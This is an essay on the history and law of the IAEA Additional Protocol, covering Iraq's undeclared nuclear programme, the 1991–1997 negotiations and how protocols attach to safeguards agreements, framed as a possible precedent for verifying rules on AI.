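# The IAEA Additional Protocol and whether opt-in protocols could give an existing body AI verification powers

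## Inspections before 1991 and what was found in Iraq

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state can choose to sign with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. It adds to the state's older inspection agreement by requiring the state to tell the Agency more about its nuclear industry and to let inspectors visit more places. The Agency's Board of Governors approved the model text in 1997, after inspectors had uncovered a large weapons programme in Iraq, a country the Agency had been visiting twice a year. In 2024, by the IAEA's count, the protocol was in force in 137 of the 182 states with a comprehensive inspection agreement. Governments did this without amending the Agency's founding treaty or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes the protocol a precedent worth testing for anyone who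 would like an existing body to verify rules on artificial intelligence.

### The Agency and its three kinds of agreement

The IAEA began work in 1957 under its Statute, a treaty of 1956. Article II requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance is not used for any military purpose. Its authority to inspect comes from Article III.A.5, which allows it to apply safeguards, the declarations, inspections and measurements it uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. It may apply them to material and equipment that it supplied. Outside its own projects, it may apply them only to nuclear activities and only on request, either when the parties to an arrangement between states ask or when a single state asks for them on "any of that State's activities in the field of atomic energy".

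All member states sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year and gives each member one vote. It approves the budget and any amendment to the Statute, and it elects 22 of the 35 members of the Board of Governors. The outgoing Board designates the others, which are the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology and the most advanced country in any region those ten leave out. The Board makes most of the decisions. It votes by simple majority on nearly everything except the budget, and no member has a veto. The Director General, who heads the staff, needs the Board's approval to conclude any safeguards agreement.

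Under the Statute alone, a state never has to ask for inspections. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, removes that choice for most countries. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). Under Article III, every other party must accept safeguards in an agreement negotiated with the Agency. Talks must start by the day the state deposits its ratification and finish within 18 months.

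The NPT therefore creates the duty, but inspectors gain their rights only when a state's own agreement takes effect, and governments have often been slow to bring these agreements into force. In September 2002, according to an IAEA booklet, 49 of the 182 non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT still had no agreement in force. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force only in 2026, as the European Union noted in a statement to the Board.

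These states sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows a model text that the Agency numbered INFCIRC/153 (short for "information circular"). The agreement puts all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards for as long as the state stays in the NPT. About 100 of the states with such agreements have little or no nuclear material, and they have added a protocol that suspends most of the detailed procedures.

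India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the NPT and have item-specific agreements. These are based on an older model, INFCIRC/66, and cover only listed facilities, material and equipment, so inspectors have no right to visit an unlisted reactor, even one next door to a listed site. Article III does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but they have concluded voluntary offer agreements. Under these, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, the state offers certain facilities, the Agency selects some of them, and the state may withdraw material as the agreement provides. The IAEA's *Legally bound* gives the example of the United Kingdom, where the Agency safeguards large amounts of plutonium on this basis.

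### How a routine inspection works

Routine inspection combines bookkeeping with physical checks. INFCIRC/153 sets out the procedure paragraph by paragraph and is included in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect, the government sends the Agency an initial report on all nuclear material the agreement covers. It also supplies design information for each facility, which the Agency uses to divide plants into "material balance areas", zones where staff can measure what enters, what leaves and what remains. The Agency also picks "strategic points", where inspectors will measure, take samples or rely on cameras and seals. The two sides write these points into a technical annex called the Subsidiary Arrangements. From then on, the operator keeps records,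 and the state reports every change in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred.

Inspectors compare the reports with the operator's records, make their own measurements, check that the instruments are properly calibrated and obtain duplicate samples. Every so often the operator takes a physical inventory, and the accounts have to balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock as measured

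Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should then hold 520 kg. If the stocktaking shows 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for, and the Agency has to judge whether ordinary measurement error could explain the difference. In its technical conclusion, the Agency reports the amount unaccounted for in each material balance area over a stated period, with its limits of accuracy.

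The states that negotiated the model limited routine inspectors' access to the strategic points and the records, and also capped their working time. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the maximum is 30 × √E person-days a year, but never less than one and a half person-years. E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in "effective kilograms" (for plutonium, its weight in kilograms). A plant with 400 kg of plutonium could receive up to 600 person-days of inspection a year, and one with four times as much could receive only twice that. Places with five effective kilograms or less get at most one routine inspection a year.

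Inspections before 1991 were well suited to detecting one kind of cheating, in which a government declares its nuclear material and later diverts some of it. Paragraph 28 of the model safeguards agreement states the objective as "timely detection of diversion" of significant quantities, and deterrence through the risk of early detection.

### What Iraq declared, and what it had

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969. Its declared facilities were at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad. Inspectors went there twice a year and saw two research reactors, a small fuel fabrication laboratory and a store. These occupied little more than a quarter of the large site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a member of the Agency's inspection team. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but nobody at the Agency had hard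 information.

On 3 April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687. It required Iraq to declare everything it had that could be used for nuclear weapons. It also called on the Agency to carry out immediate inspections and to draw up, within 45 days, a plan to destroy, remove or disable what inspectors found. A new UN Special Commission could designate further sites for them to visit. The Council imposed this authority on a defeated country, outside Iraq's safeguards agreement, and the Agency's inspectors had never had comparable powers.

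Iraq first replied, on 18 April, that it had no weapons-usable material. Nine days later it sent a second declaration, which listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. Thorne treats this as Iraq's first admission that it had some material and facilities unknown to the Agency, but the Agency reports in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* describe the material in it as only what Iraq had already declared. The declaration left out Iraq's enrichment plants, its weapons development sites and the factories that supplied them.

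The first team, with 35 members, arrived in mid-May and found Tuwaitha in ruins, with a direct hit on every important building. Iraqi staff readily helped with the declared nuclear fuel and showed inspectors the pits on farmland where they had buried the irradiated part of it at the height of the bombing. But elsewhere on the site, somebody had stripped the wrecked buildings of equipment, damaged some of them further after the air raids, scattered debris from other places and burned records. At Tarmiya, which Iraq had declared as a transformer factory, the team noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, neither of which made sense for that purpose.

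Reconnaissance photographs from governments then showed that Iraqis had dug up large disc-shaped objects outside Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors left. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya and helped identify the discs as magnets for enriching uranium.

The second team spent late June looking for the equipment. Guards at a military camp kept the inspectors out for three days, and the equipment was gone when they got in. After new information indicated that it was at another camp, the team arrived there without notice. Guards again refused entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back gate. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. On 7 July, under pressure from the Security Council, Iraq submitted a much longer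 declaration that covered three enrichment methods, plutonium separation, and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some of the uranium came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some from Iraq's own phosphate ore.

### Three ways to enrich uranium

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a fission chain reaction, and a bomb needs a far higher share. Iraq had put most of its enrichment effort into electromagnetic separation. In this method, large magnets bend a beam of charged particles made from uranium tetrachloride, and the lighter uranium-235 curves slightly more tightly into a separate collector. The United States had abandoned the machines, called calutrons, once it had another method working. Thorne disagreed with commentators who dismissed Iraq's effort as obsolete, arguing that computers and advances in particle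 accelerators had made the method far more promising for a government that did not mind the cost. Tarmiya was the main plant, and Iraq planned a duplicate at Ash Sharqat. According to the Acronym Institute's summary of the Agency's conclusions, Iraq made the tetrachloride feed in industrial quantities.

Iraq's work on gas centrifuges was further behind. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Iraq was preparing to manufacture centrifuges at Al Furat, but the Agency found no sign that uranium hexafluoride production had gone beyond laboratory scale. Iraq also worked on chemical enrichment, which uses a slight difference in how the two isotopes divide between chemical compounds. The Iraqis wanted this method to supply low-enriched feed that would make the calutrons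 more productive. According to a later IAEA report, nearly all of that work took place at Tuwaitha.

Iraq had also done other secret work at Tuwaitha, the declared site. Before the first inspection it had removed electromagnetic separation equipment from buildings there, and in October it acknowledged weapons research at the site. Iraqi scientists had also irradiated nuclear material in the IRT-5000, one of the two reactors that inspectors visited, and had separated plutonium from it three times in the site's own shielded laboratory. They obtained about five grams (six, according to Thorne), while a weapon requires kilograms.

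In September the sixth team, acting on intelligence, entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found the weapons project's files. Iraqi officials took most of the papers, returned them about six hours later without those on weapon design, and then held the inspectors in a car park for days when they refused to hand over the rest. One progress report described work on an implosion bomb's initiator, the component that starts the chain reaction. Iraq conceded in October that it had built its site at Al Atheer partly to serve the weapons programme. The Agency found no indication that Iraq had produced a weapon or more than a few grams of weapon-usable material.

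### Why the inspections had missed it

Inspectors could detect material missing from a state's nuclear accounts, but Iraq's 400 tonnes of uranium had never been entered in them. The model agreement exempts mining and ore processing from routine checks. Iraq, however, had gone well past that stage. It had turned some of the uranium into metal and some into calutron feed, both of which it had to declare under its comprehensive agreement.

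Kerr and Nikitin point out that a comprehensive agreement legally covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not. In practice, the Agency could inspect only what the government had declared, so the gap was mostly in its means of inspection. Access to all of Tuwaitha would have solved only part of the problem. Inspectors might well have noticed something in the other three-quarters of the site, but they would still have had no reason to go to Tarmiya.

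On paper, the Agency could go beyond routine inspections. Paragraph 73 of the model agreement allows it to make a special inspection, which can include places beyond the strategic points, if it considers the information from the state, including the results of routine inspections, inadequate for its responsibilities. But paragraph 77 requires the Agency to consult the state first and to obtain access to additional locations "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration. If action is essential and urgent, the Board can call on the state to act without delay, and if the Agency still cannot verify that no material has been diverted, the Board can report the case to the Security Council.

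Each of those steps gives a government time to move things, and in June 1991 three days were enough for Iraq to empty the camp. The harder problem was that the Agency first needed grounds to call its information inadequate. Its information came from Iraq's own reports and from visits to the places Iraq had listed, and the two agreed. Other governments held what little evidence there was of anything Iraq had not reported, and the Agency's team received edited versions only after the war.

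## Which new powers needed fresh consent, 1991 to 1997

In December 1991, Hans Blix, the Agency's Director General, told the Board that inspectors needed more information about where to look, because no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly for hidden plants. He wanted the Agency to make more use of the information it already held and to accept outside information, even from newspapers and intelligence services, as long as its staff examined it critically. Some governments thought the Agency should rely only on official channels. Blix granted that people might pass on information for ulterior motives, but he thought refusing all of it would be a worse mistake.

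Over the next five years the Agency's staff, known as the Secretariat, drew up a long list of powers they wanted inspectors to have. Lawyers and governments then had to work out which of these powers states had already agreed to.

### What the Board could do under the old agreements

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that, in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the Agency must check both the correctness and the completeness of declarations, meaning whether what the state declared is accurate and whether it declared everything. The Board had asked for both checks in September 1991 for South Africa, which had secretly built and dismantled nuclear weapons before joining the NPT that July. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995), the drafters of the model agreement had already considered completeness.

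The Board also reaffirmed the IAEA's right to make special inspections and asked states to send design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear plant. Under the older rule, they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, when construction was usually well advanced. This change needed no new treaty because the deadline was in the Subsidiary Arrangements, not in the safeguards agreements.

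Trade was harder because the Secretariat wanted states to report their exports, imports and production of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and some of this clearly went beyond their safeguards agreements. This is according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), a history that Brookhaven National Laboratory produced for the US Department of Energy. The Secretariat therefore proposed a voluntary scheme, and in February 1993 the Board agreed on a list of items for states to report. An idea to have the Agency verify certain imports was dropped.

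### North Korea refuses a special inspection

The Agency soon had to use the strongest power it had under the old agreements. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and its government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The Agency's analysis of samples indicated that the country had done so several times. US satellite images then pointed to two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that looked like stores for waste from this work. The Agency wanted to sample the waste to help work out how much plutonium the country had made, though it did not suspect that plutonium was hidden there.

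In February 1993 Blix asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. On 25 February the Board decided, without a vote, that access was "essential and urgent", a phrase from the model agreement. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, and it reported the case to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty, and inspectors never got into the two sites.

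The case strengthened the Agency's legal position. The Board had accepted that, under an ordinary comprehensive agreement, the Agency could demand entry to places a state had not declared, and could use another government's satellite images to choose them. But the special inspection had failed to get inspectors in. Requesting one came close to accusing the state, which gave its government a strong reason to resist. The Agency did not formally demand another in the following two decades. Its staff needed a form of access they could use regularly, without first building a case against the state.

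### Programme 93+2

In April 1993 the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of experts that advises the Director General, recommended improvements to safeguards. The group thought that the Agency could adopt some access arrangements from the new Chemical Weapons Convention, including its rules for challenge inspections, without changing the model safeguards agreement. When the Board discussed the group's report in June, Germany said that existing agreements probably did not cover most of the new arrangements, which would require further bilateral agreements. The United States suggested adding protocols to the existing agreements.

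The Board asked for concrete proposals, and in December 1993 the Secretariat presented a programme to evaluate the technical, financial and legal sides of reform within two years. According to the Acronym Institute, it was called "Programme 93+2" because the original deadline was the conference in April and May 1995 at which the parties to the NPT would review the treaty and decide whether to extend it. From the start, the Secretariat told governments that any measure beyond the scope of existing agreements would require further undertakings from the states concerned.

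Twenty countries took part, some by hosting field trials and others by providing experts or doing development work. Several drew up a trial version of an "Expanded Declaration", in which a government describes its whole nuclear programme, including plans and research as well as stocks of material. Writing it took Canada's officials two person-months, Australia's one person-month and Finland's three person-weeks. The Swedish and Finnish authorities estimated that the combined approach they had tested would reduce their own inspection work by about 20 per cent. These countries were well run and willing, so the trials could show that the paperwork was light for them but gave little evidence about governments with something to hide.

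### An implied power or a written one

The Secretariat's proposals reached the Board in February 1995 in document GOV/2784. Paragraph 22 covers how to decide whether an existing agreement authorises a particular measure. The Secretariat started from Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which the parties interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. It then described two ways of applying that rule.

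The safeguards agreements could be read in two ways. On the first reading, they oblige the Agency to verify that no declared material has been diverted and that there is no undeclared material, so they must also give it the powers this task requires. On the second, more restrictive reading, the Agency may well have that duty, but it has only the specific powers that the text spells out.

The two readings differ on a workshop that makes centrifuge parts but has never held uranium. Under the first reading, the state must tell the Agency about the workshop, because the Agency cannot rule out a secret enrichment plant without knowing who makes centrifuges. Under the second, the state need not report the workshop, because the state owes reports only on nuclear material and the facilities that handle it.

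The Secretariat adopted neither reading in full. It said that it had looked for the authority existing agreements granted, explicitly or implicitly, but was not claiming that they granted all the authority it needed. It also wrote that, on the Agency's side, the Board had the final say on interpretation.

When the Board met in March, most speakers who addressed the legal point wanted new consent. Sudan, speaking for the Group of 77, the caucus of developing countries, said a number of the measures went beyond existing arrangements and needed further authority. France, speaking for the European Union, said such measures would require an additional, explicit and voluntary commitment from each state concerned. Egypt preferred the restrictive reading outright.

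Spain, although a member of the EU, argued for a more flexible approach. It warned against excessive formalism, pointed to the agreements' purpose of preventing the diversion of nuclear material, and saw nothing in the proposals that openly contradicted the agreements. If governments agreed, it argued, the Board or the General Conference could adopt a declaration interpreting the existing agreements without amending them.

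The Secretariat replied that the Board could interpret the Statute and the model agreement liberally. But the agreements in force were contracts between the Agency and individual states, and one party could not decide alone what they meant. States could voluntarily let inspectors do more, but they could also withdraw that permission. The Agency needed a more stable arrangement, so it would have to conclude a further legal instrument with each state.

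That reply was hard to answer. Spain's declaration would have been quicker than a negotiation and would probably have persuaded governments that were already cooperating. But a government that disagreed with it could have refused inspectors access and taken the question to arbitration. The countries where the Agency most needed new powers were the least likely to accept the Board's reading of the agreements they had signed.

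In December 1995, Germany said the special inspection already gave the Agency an effective tool for confrontations. In those cases, it said, the Agency needed a new "safeguards culture" in which states gave their full support. This fits with Germany's earlier view that most of the new measures required fresh agreement, since special inspections are meant for crises and the new measures were for use every year.

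At the March meeting, the Board also approved a summing-up in which its chairman restated the Board's position that the safeguards system should be designed to verify that declarations were both correct and complete. Within weeks, governments were arguing about the status of that result. According to a summary record of the NPT conference (United Nations, 1995), the Australian delegate said that the Board had taken a decision, while others wanted to speak only of the chairman's conclusions. The delegate suggested that the conference welcome the "outcome" of the meeting.

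### Part 1 and Part 2

In May 1995 the Secretariat divided its proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained the measures that it believed it could carry out under existing agreements and that would be useful early. Part 2 contained those for which it would seek new authority. The Secretariat described the division as a practical step to speed things up and insisted that the two parts still formed one package. In June the Board took note of the plan to carry out Part 1 and urged states to cooperate, on the understanding that the Secretariat would first discuss the details and any concerns with each state.

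A year later the Agency's lawyers set out the division in a table, listing each measure with the relevant paragraphs of the model agreement. They often placed the same technique on both sides, depending on where inspectors would use it. The best example is environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces or collect small samples and a laboratory looks for traces of uranium or plutonium that could reveal undeclared work.

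| Measure | Existing agreements were enough | Fresh consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental sampling | At strategic points, during routine inspections | During visits to places that only the new authority would open |
| Arriving without notice | Routine inspections at strategic points | Other places on the same site, during an inspection or a check of its design |
| Information on research | Work that uses nuclear material | State-backed work that uses none |

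The lawyers usually found existing authority for a measure where there was nuclear material or a plant designed to handle it. They proposed to ask for new authority for measures at uranium mines, equipment factories, and laboratories that worked without nuclear material. A few items were harder to classify. For example, they judged that the Agency could demand a description of every building on a nuclear site only in limited cases, depending on the site's layout.

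The Secretariat began to apply Part 1 without waiting for the rest. It wrote to every state with a comprehensive agreement, explaining its plans. By the end of June 1997, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells, the shielded rooms in which operators handle highly radioactive material, in 26 states. Inspectors could then compare later samples with the baseline and with the operator's declarations. If such sampling had been available and routine in the 1980s, it might have exposed the plutonium work in Iraq's shielded laboratory at Tuwaitha, but not the plant at Tarmiya.

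### One text instead of many

The Secretariat's first idea for Part 2 was to let each state choose the legal form of its consent. A government could extend its Subsidiary Arrangements, exchange letters with the Agency or sign a protocol, depending on its legal situation and its view of what its safeguards agreement already allowed.

This was attractive because a government that read its agreement broadly could treat the new measures as details and settle them by letter, while one that read it narrowly could take a protocol to its parliament. But the choice of form would also have shown how each government read its old agreement. After a few years, some states would have been on record as believing that the Agency already had the powers and others as believing that it did not, and there might have been differences over what each group had accepted.

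When the Board discussed the idea in June 1995, the EU called for identical terms for every state concerned, in instruments with the same legal force as the safeguards agreements. The United States would accept different forms as long as they were binding and had the same content. It saw a further benefit in not having to debate the exact limits of the existing powers. By November the Secretariat had drafted a protocol.

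Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that governments chose a single instrument because it would be uniform and avoid differing interpretations. They also remark on how little the Board debated the underlying legal question, given how much depended on the answer. I think the American argument is the best explanation. A government could sign the protocol while believing that it added a great deal or almost nothing, and inspectors would have the same rights either way.

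### Committee 24

On 14 June 1996 the Board set up a committee, the 24th in its series, to turn the Secretariat's draft into a model that all governments could accept. Membership was open to every IAEA member and to any other state that had a comprehensive agreement or was required by the NPT to conclude one. Sixty-one states attended each of the first three sessions. Non-members of the Agency stayed away from at least the first two, although the Agency later asked them to sign the result.

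The committee met in July and October 1996 and in January and April 1997. It worked through six complete drafts. The Secretariat wrote the first three, and the committee's chairman wrote the rest. He put disputed wording in square brackets and tried to remove the brackets at each round. The January session took 19 daytime and seven evening meetings. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), another Brookhaven paper, attributes the speed of the talks to the fairly complete draft they started from. The five years of argument before that draft must have helped too, because governments had already rejected or softened the proposals they liked least.

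Delegates spent much of their time on how far a government could commit private companies and landowners, and on whether the nuclear-weapon states would accept any of the new measures. They also disagreed about who had to consent to changes in the protocol's two technical annexes, which would need updating as technology changed. One annex lists activities that a state must declare, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, and the other lists equipment whose export it must report. Spain and Mexico wanted each change approved by both the General Conference and the Board, on which they did not always have a seat. Egypt and Syria wanted every state to approve each change for itself. Finland proposed that a change should take effect after 90 days unless a state entered a reservation.

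The Secretariat answered that governments increasingly let an international body update technical agreements without seeking each party's consent again, and the United States warned against rigidity. The committee sided with them. The Board can amend the lists after hearing from a working group that any member may join, and each state with a protocol must apply the change within four months. A government that signs the protocol therefore consents in advance to later versions of its lists. The concession was limited, since the Board cannot use this procedure to add new kinds of access.

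The foreword shows a smaller shift in the same direction. An early draft described the model as meant for states "willing to" strengthen safeguards. Algeria proposed replacing this with "in order to", and the committee accepted the change without discussion. Rosenthal and colleagues read this and a similar change as implying that states with comprehensive agreements ought to accept a protocol. But nobody proposed making acceptance a duty. The Secretariat had told the Board in 1996 that it would submit the protocol to individual states "for their consent", and each state's consent has been required since.

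The committee agreed on its text on 3 April 1997. The Board approved it unchanged at a special session on 15 May, and Blix wrote to each state with a safeguards agreement, inviting it to conclude a protocol.

### Did asking for the powers weaken the claim to have them?

A sceptical government could ask why the Agency had spent years negotiating a protocol to look for undeclared nuclear activities if it already had the authority to do so. Rosenthal and colleagues note that some of the Board's actions between 1991 and 1997 suggest that the Agency might be able to apply the protocol's measures even in states that have not signed one, but that the protocol's very existence suggests otherwise "politically, if not also legally".

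The objection confuses the Agency's task with its tools. On the task, the record favours the Agency. The Board asked for checks of completeness in South Africa in 1991, in general terms in 1992 and in North Korea in February 1993, months before the Secretariat launched Programme 93+2. The Board was already enforcing this duty before anyone had thought of the protocol, so the protocol cannot have been its source. The drafting history of the model agreement also supports the Agency, because the negotiators rejected one government's proposal to limit inspection to the material a state reported and wrote "all" nuclear material instead.

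The objection is largely right about the tools. The Agency's own lawyers drew up a table that listed research without nuclear material, equipment factories and most of the ground on a nuclear site as needing new authority. A state that declines the protocol can cite that table against the Agency. The lawyers tried to limit the damage with a footnote saying that the proposals were not intended to affect the right to special inspections, but the Agency hardly ever uses that right, so it is a poor substitute for regular access.

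It is less clear that the Agency gave up much. It had never exercised the powers in the second column, and the Group of 77 and the EU had both told it in March 1995 that it would need new commitments to go beyond existing agreements. If it had insisted on the broad reading, it would have faced a dispute with most of its members and quite possibly gained no new access anywhere. The concession matters mainly in states that never sign a protocol. In a 2002 booklet, the IAEA told governments that it needed a protocol in force to be sure that a country had no undeclared material or activities. The Agency says that it has a duty to look for them with or without a protocol, but its policy is not to report that a country is free of them unless that country has a protocol.

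### The state-level concept

The argument over interpretation resumed about fifteen years later, because of a change that had started in Part 1. Before 1991 the Agency planned and judged inspections plant by plant. During the 1990s its staff began to assess all the information they had on a country together, and after 2000 they began to plan inspections that way too. Two countries with identical reactors might then receive different amounts of attention, depending on what else each could do with nuclear material and what else the Agency knew about them. The Agency called this the "state-level concept" and regarded it as a better way of using the rights it already had.

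From 2012 Russia led the objections, and several other states shared some of its doubts. They feared that inspectors would treat countries unequally on subjective grounds and rely on material from foreign intelligence services, and they complained that the Secretariat had developed the concept without the Board's approval. Some critics went further and reopened the question of completeness, arguing that the Board's earlier statements had concerned particular countries or were only chairmen's summaries. In their view, the Agency could follow up signs of undeclared work but had no right to search for them.

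The Agency's defenders had good answers to most of these criticisms. South Africa and North Korea had signed the same standard agreement as everyone else. In June 1992 the Board had also used a chairman's summary to report Romania to the Security Council, after the country's new government revealed that its predecessor had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. Inspectors were also unlikely to find signs of undeclared nuclear activity if they weren't allowed to look for them.

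Lawyers also disagreed about the history. In Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a critic of the Agency's position called the Brookhaven study more credible than his opponent's sources, because those included little about the views of countries other than the United States. The study does cover more governments, but it records what they said in the 1990s. That is good evidence of how they then interpreted agreements signed in the 1970s and weaker evidence of what the drafters meant.

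In September 2012 the General Conference asked for a report on the concept. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, delivered one in August 2013, but it did not satisfy the critics. After a year of consultations he issued a much longer one. In it he assured governments that the concept gave the Agency no additional rights and that his staff would apply it strictly within each state's own safeguards agreement. He also said they would not use it to obtain from a state without an Additional Protocol the information and access that only a protocol provides.

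## How a protocol attaches to an agreement already in force

The model text that the Board approved in May 1997 has blanks for a country's name. It creates no obligations until a government and the Agency conclude a protocol based on it and attach that protocol to their existing safeguards agreement.

### From the model to a protocol in force

How much a state can negotiate depends on its existing safeguards agreement. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept every measure in the model protocol, so its officials mostly have to insert the right cross-references and decide how the protocol will enter into force. Nuclear-weapon states and countries with item-specific agreements can choose which measures to accept, according to the IAEA's short official guide, *Additional Protocol*.

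The Board must then approve each protocol separately and authorise the Director General to conclude and implement it. The Board cannot impose a protocol on a state that does not want one. Because it decides by majority, one hostile government cannot stop another from accepting inspections.

After that the government signs. Under Article 17 it can choose to be bound on signing or on the day the Agency receives written notice that the state has met its constitutional requirements, which usually means that parliament has approved the protocol. The second route can take years. In March 2023, 13 states had signed a protocol but had not yet brought it into force.

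Before its protocol enters into force, a state can declare at any time that it will apply the protocol provisionally. Article 17 has no rule on how provisional application ends. Under the general law of treaties, a state can end it by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party, so inspectors' access is much less secure in a state applying the protocol provisionally than in one whose protocol is in force. Iran, which never ratified its protocol, has twice stopped applying it.

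Most governments also need new laws. Inspections under the older agreements take place at nuclear plants, which governments already license and regulate. The protocol extends to private companies that may never have handled uranium, and a ministry often has no legal power to make such a company fill in a declaration or admit a foreign inspector. Rosenthal and colleagues describe how Committee 24 had to avoid both badly weakening the protocol and greatly expanding national laws on private business.

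Under the Secretariat's first draft, inspectors had to take account of a state's constitutional limits on searches when they asked to visit places without nuclear material. Belgium wanted the duty to supply information to depend on national law too. Such limits could have let a government excuse itself from almost anything, because states write their own laws and some can rewrite their constitutions fairly easily. The committee settled on a narrower formula. A government must make "every reasonable effort" to report certain private research, and if it cannot get inspectors into a company's premises, it must make the same effort to satisfy them by other means.

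Egypt also asked for a paragraph in the preamble about existing constitutional obligations and "the demands of sovereignty". Chile, Iran, Syria and a few others supported it. A larger group, including the United States, Germany and South Africa, replied that a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts a treaty, and the chairman dropped the paragraph. France remarked that the model could not be adapted to the peculiarities of every country's constitution. In practice, a parliament has to adapt its country's law to the protocol.

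Once the protocol is in force, the state has 180 days to send its first declaration. If the state or the Agency wants Subsidiary Arrangements to settle the technical details, the two have 90 days to agree on them. The Agency may use its new rights in the meantime, so a government can't postpone visits by prolonging the negotiations.

### Article 1 and the agreement underneath

The protocol has no clauses of its own on settling disputes, amending its main text or how long it lasts. Article 1 fills these gaps by applying the provisions of the state's safeguards agreement to the protocol, as far as they are "relevant to and compatible with" it. Where the two conflict, the protocol prevails.

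The protocol and the model safeguards agreement conflict, for example, on how inspectors are appointed. Under the agreement, the Director General proposes each inspector to the state, which has 30 days to reply, and the Director General may appoint only those the state has accepted. Under the protocol, the appointment stands unless the state objects within three months, so a state can no longer delay an appointment by not replying.

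The protocol has no procedure for settling a dispute over whether it covers a particular building, so the one in the safeguards agreement applies. Under that procedure, either side can take the matter to a tribunal of three arbitrators.

Nobody in Committee 24 proposed a free-standing treaty, and no delegate objected when the Secretariat remarked that countries without a safeguards agreement would be unable to conclude a protocol. But delegates kept asking to copy clauses from the old agreement into the new text. Belgium wanted a clause on disputes, and Greece wanted one like the paragraphs that allow the Board to demand urgent action and to report a state. The Secretariat replied that the protocol would be part of an agreement that already had the usual final clauses.

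In October 1996 the chairman tried to sort the provisions of the model agreement into four lists, according to whether they applied to the protocol, applied with additions, were overridden by it or were irrelevant to it. This would have required going through all 116 paragraphs one at a time. At the request of the United States, which wanted flexibility, the committee chose a general rule instead.

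The longest argument was about whether to call the protocol "an integral part" of the safeguards agreement. Germany and Belgium wanted the phrase, while Britain, Sweden, Denmark and others preferred "additional and supplementary". The Secretariat said the legal effect would be the same. The United States suggested that the real concern was Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, which runs its own inspections and is itself a party to its members' safeguards agreements. The wording might have affected how Euratom and its members divided the work. The chairman tried using both phrases together, but this satisfied nobody, and the committee used neither.

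Germany and Belgium then asked how anyone would know that a protocol lasts as long as the safeguards agreement. The committee had deleted the clause on duration because it expected to include the words "integral part", and the text now had neither. The Secretariat confirmed that Article 1 was enough to give a protocol the same duration as the agreement. The committee attached this interpretation to its report, and the Board endorsed it when it approved the model.

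A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts as long as the state remains in the NPT, so the protocol does too. A government is free to refuse a protocol, but once it has brought one into force, it has no right to drop it and keep the safeguards agreement. To leave lawfully, it would have to withdraw from the NPT, which would do far more diplomatic damage than ending a set of extra visits. This is probably the most valuable thing the protocol gets from its base agreement, and governments obtained it without writing any provision on withdrawal.

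A protocol ends if its base agreement ends, and a state that has never concluded a safeguards agreement has nothing to attach a protocol to. Such a state can conclude both together. Timor-Leste, for example, brought a comprehensive agreement and a protocol into force in 2024.

### The amendments that governments avoided

Governments could have tried to write the new powers into the Statute or the NPT. Under Article XVIII of the Statute, a member must submit a proposed amendment to the Director General at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it. After considering the Board's observations, the Conference must approve the amendment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of all member states must then accept it under their own constitutional procedures. Once they have, the amendment applies to every member, including those that voted against it, but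 a member that cannot accept it may withdraw from the Agency.

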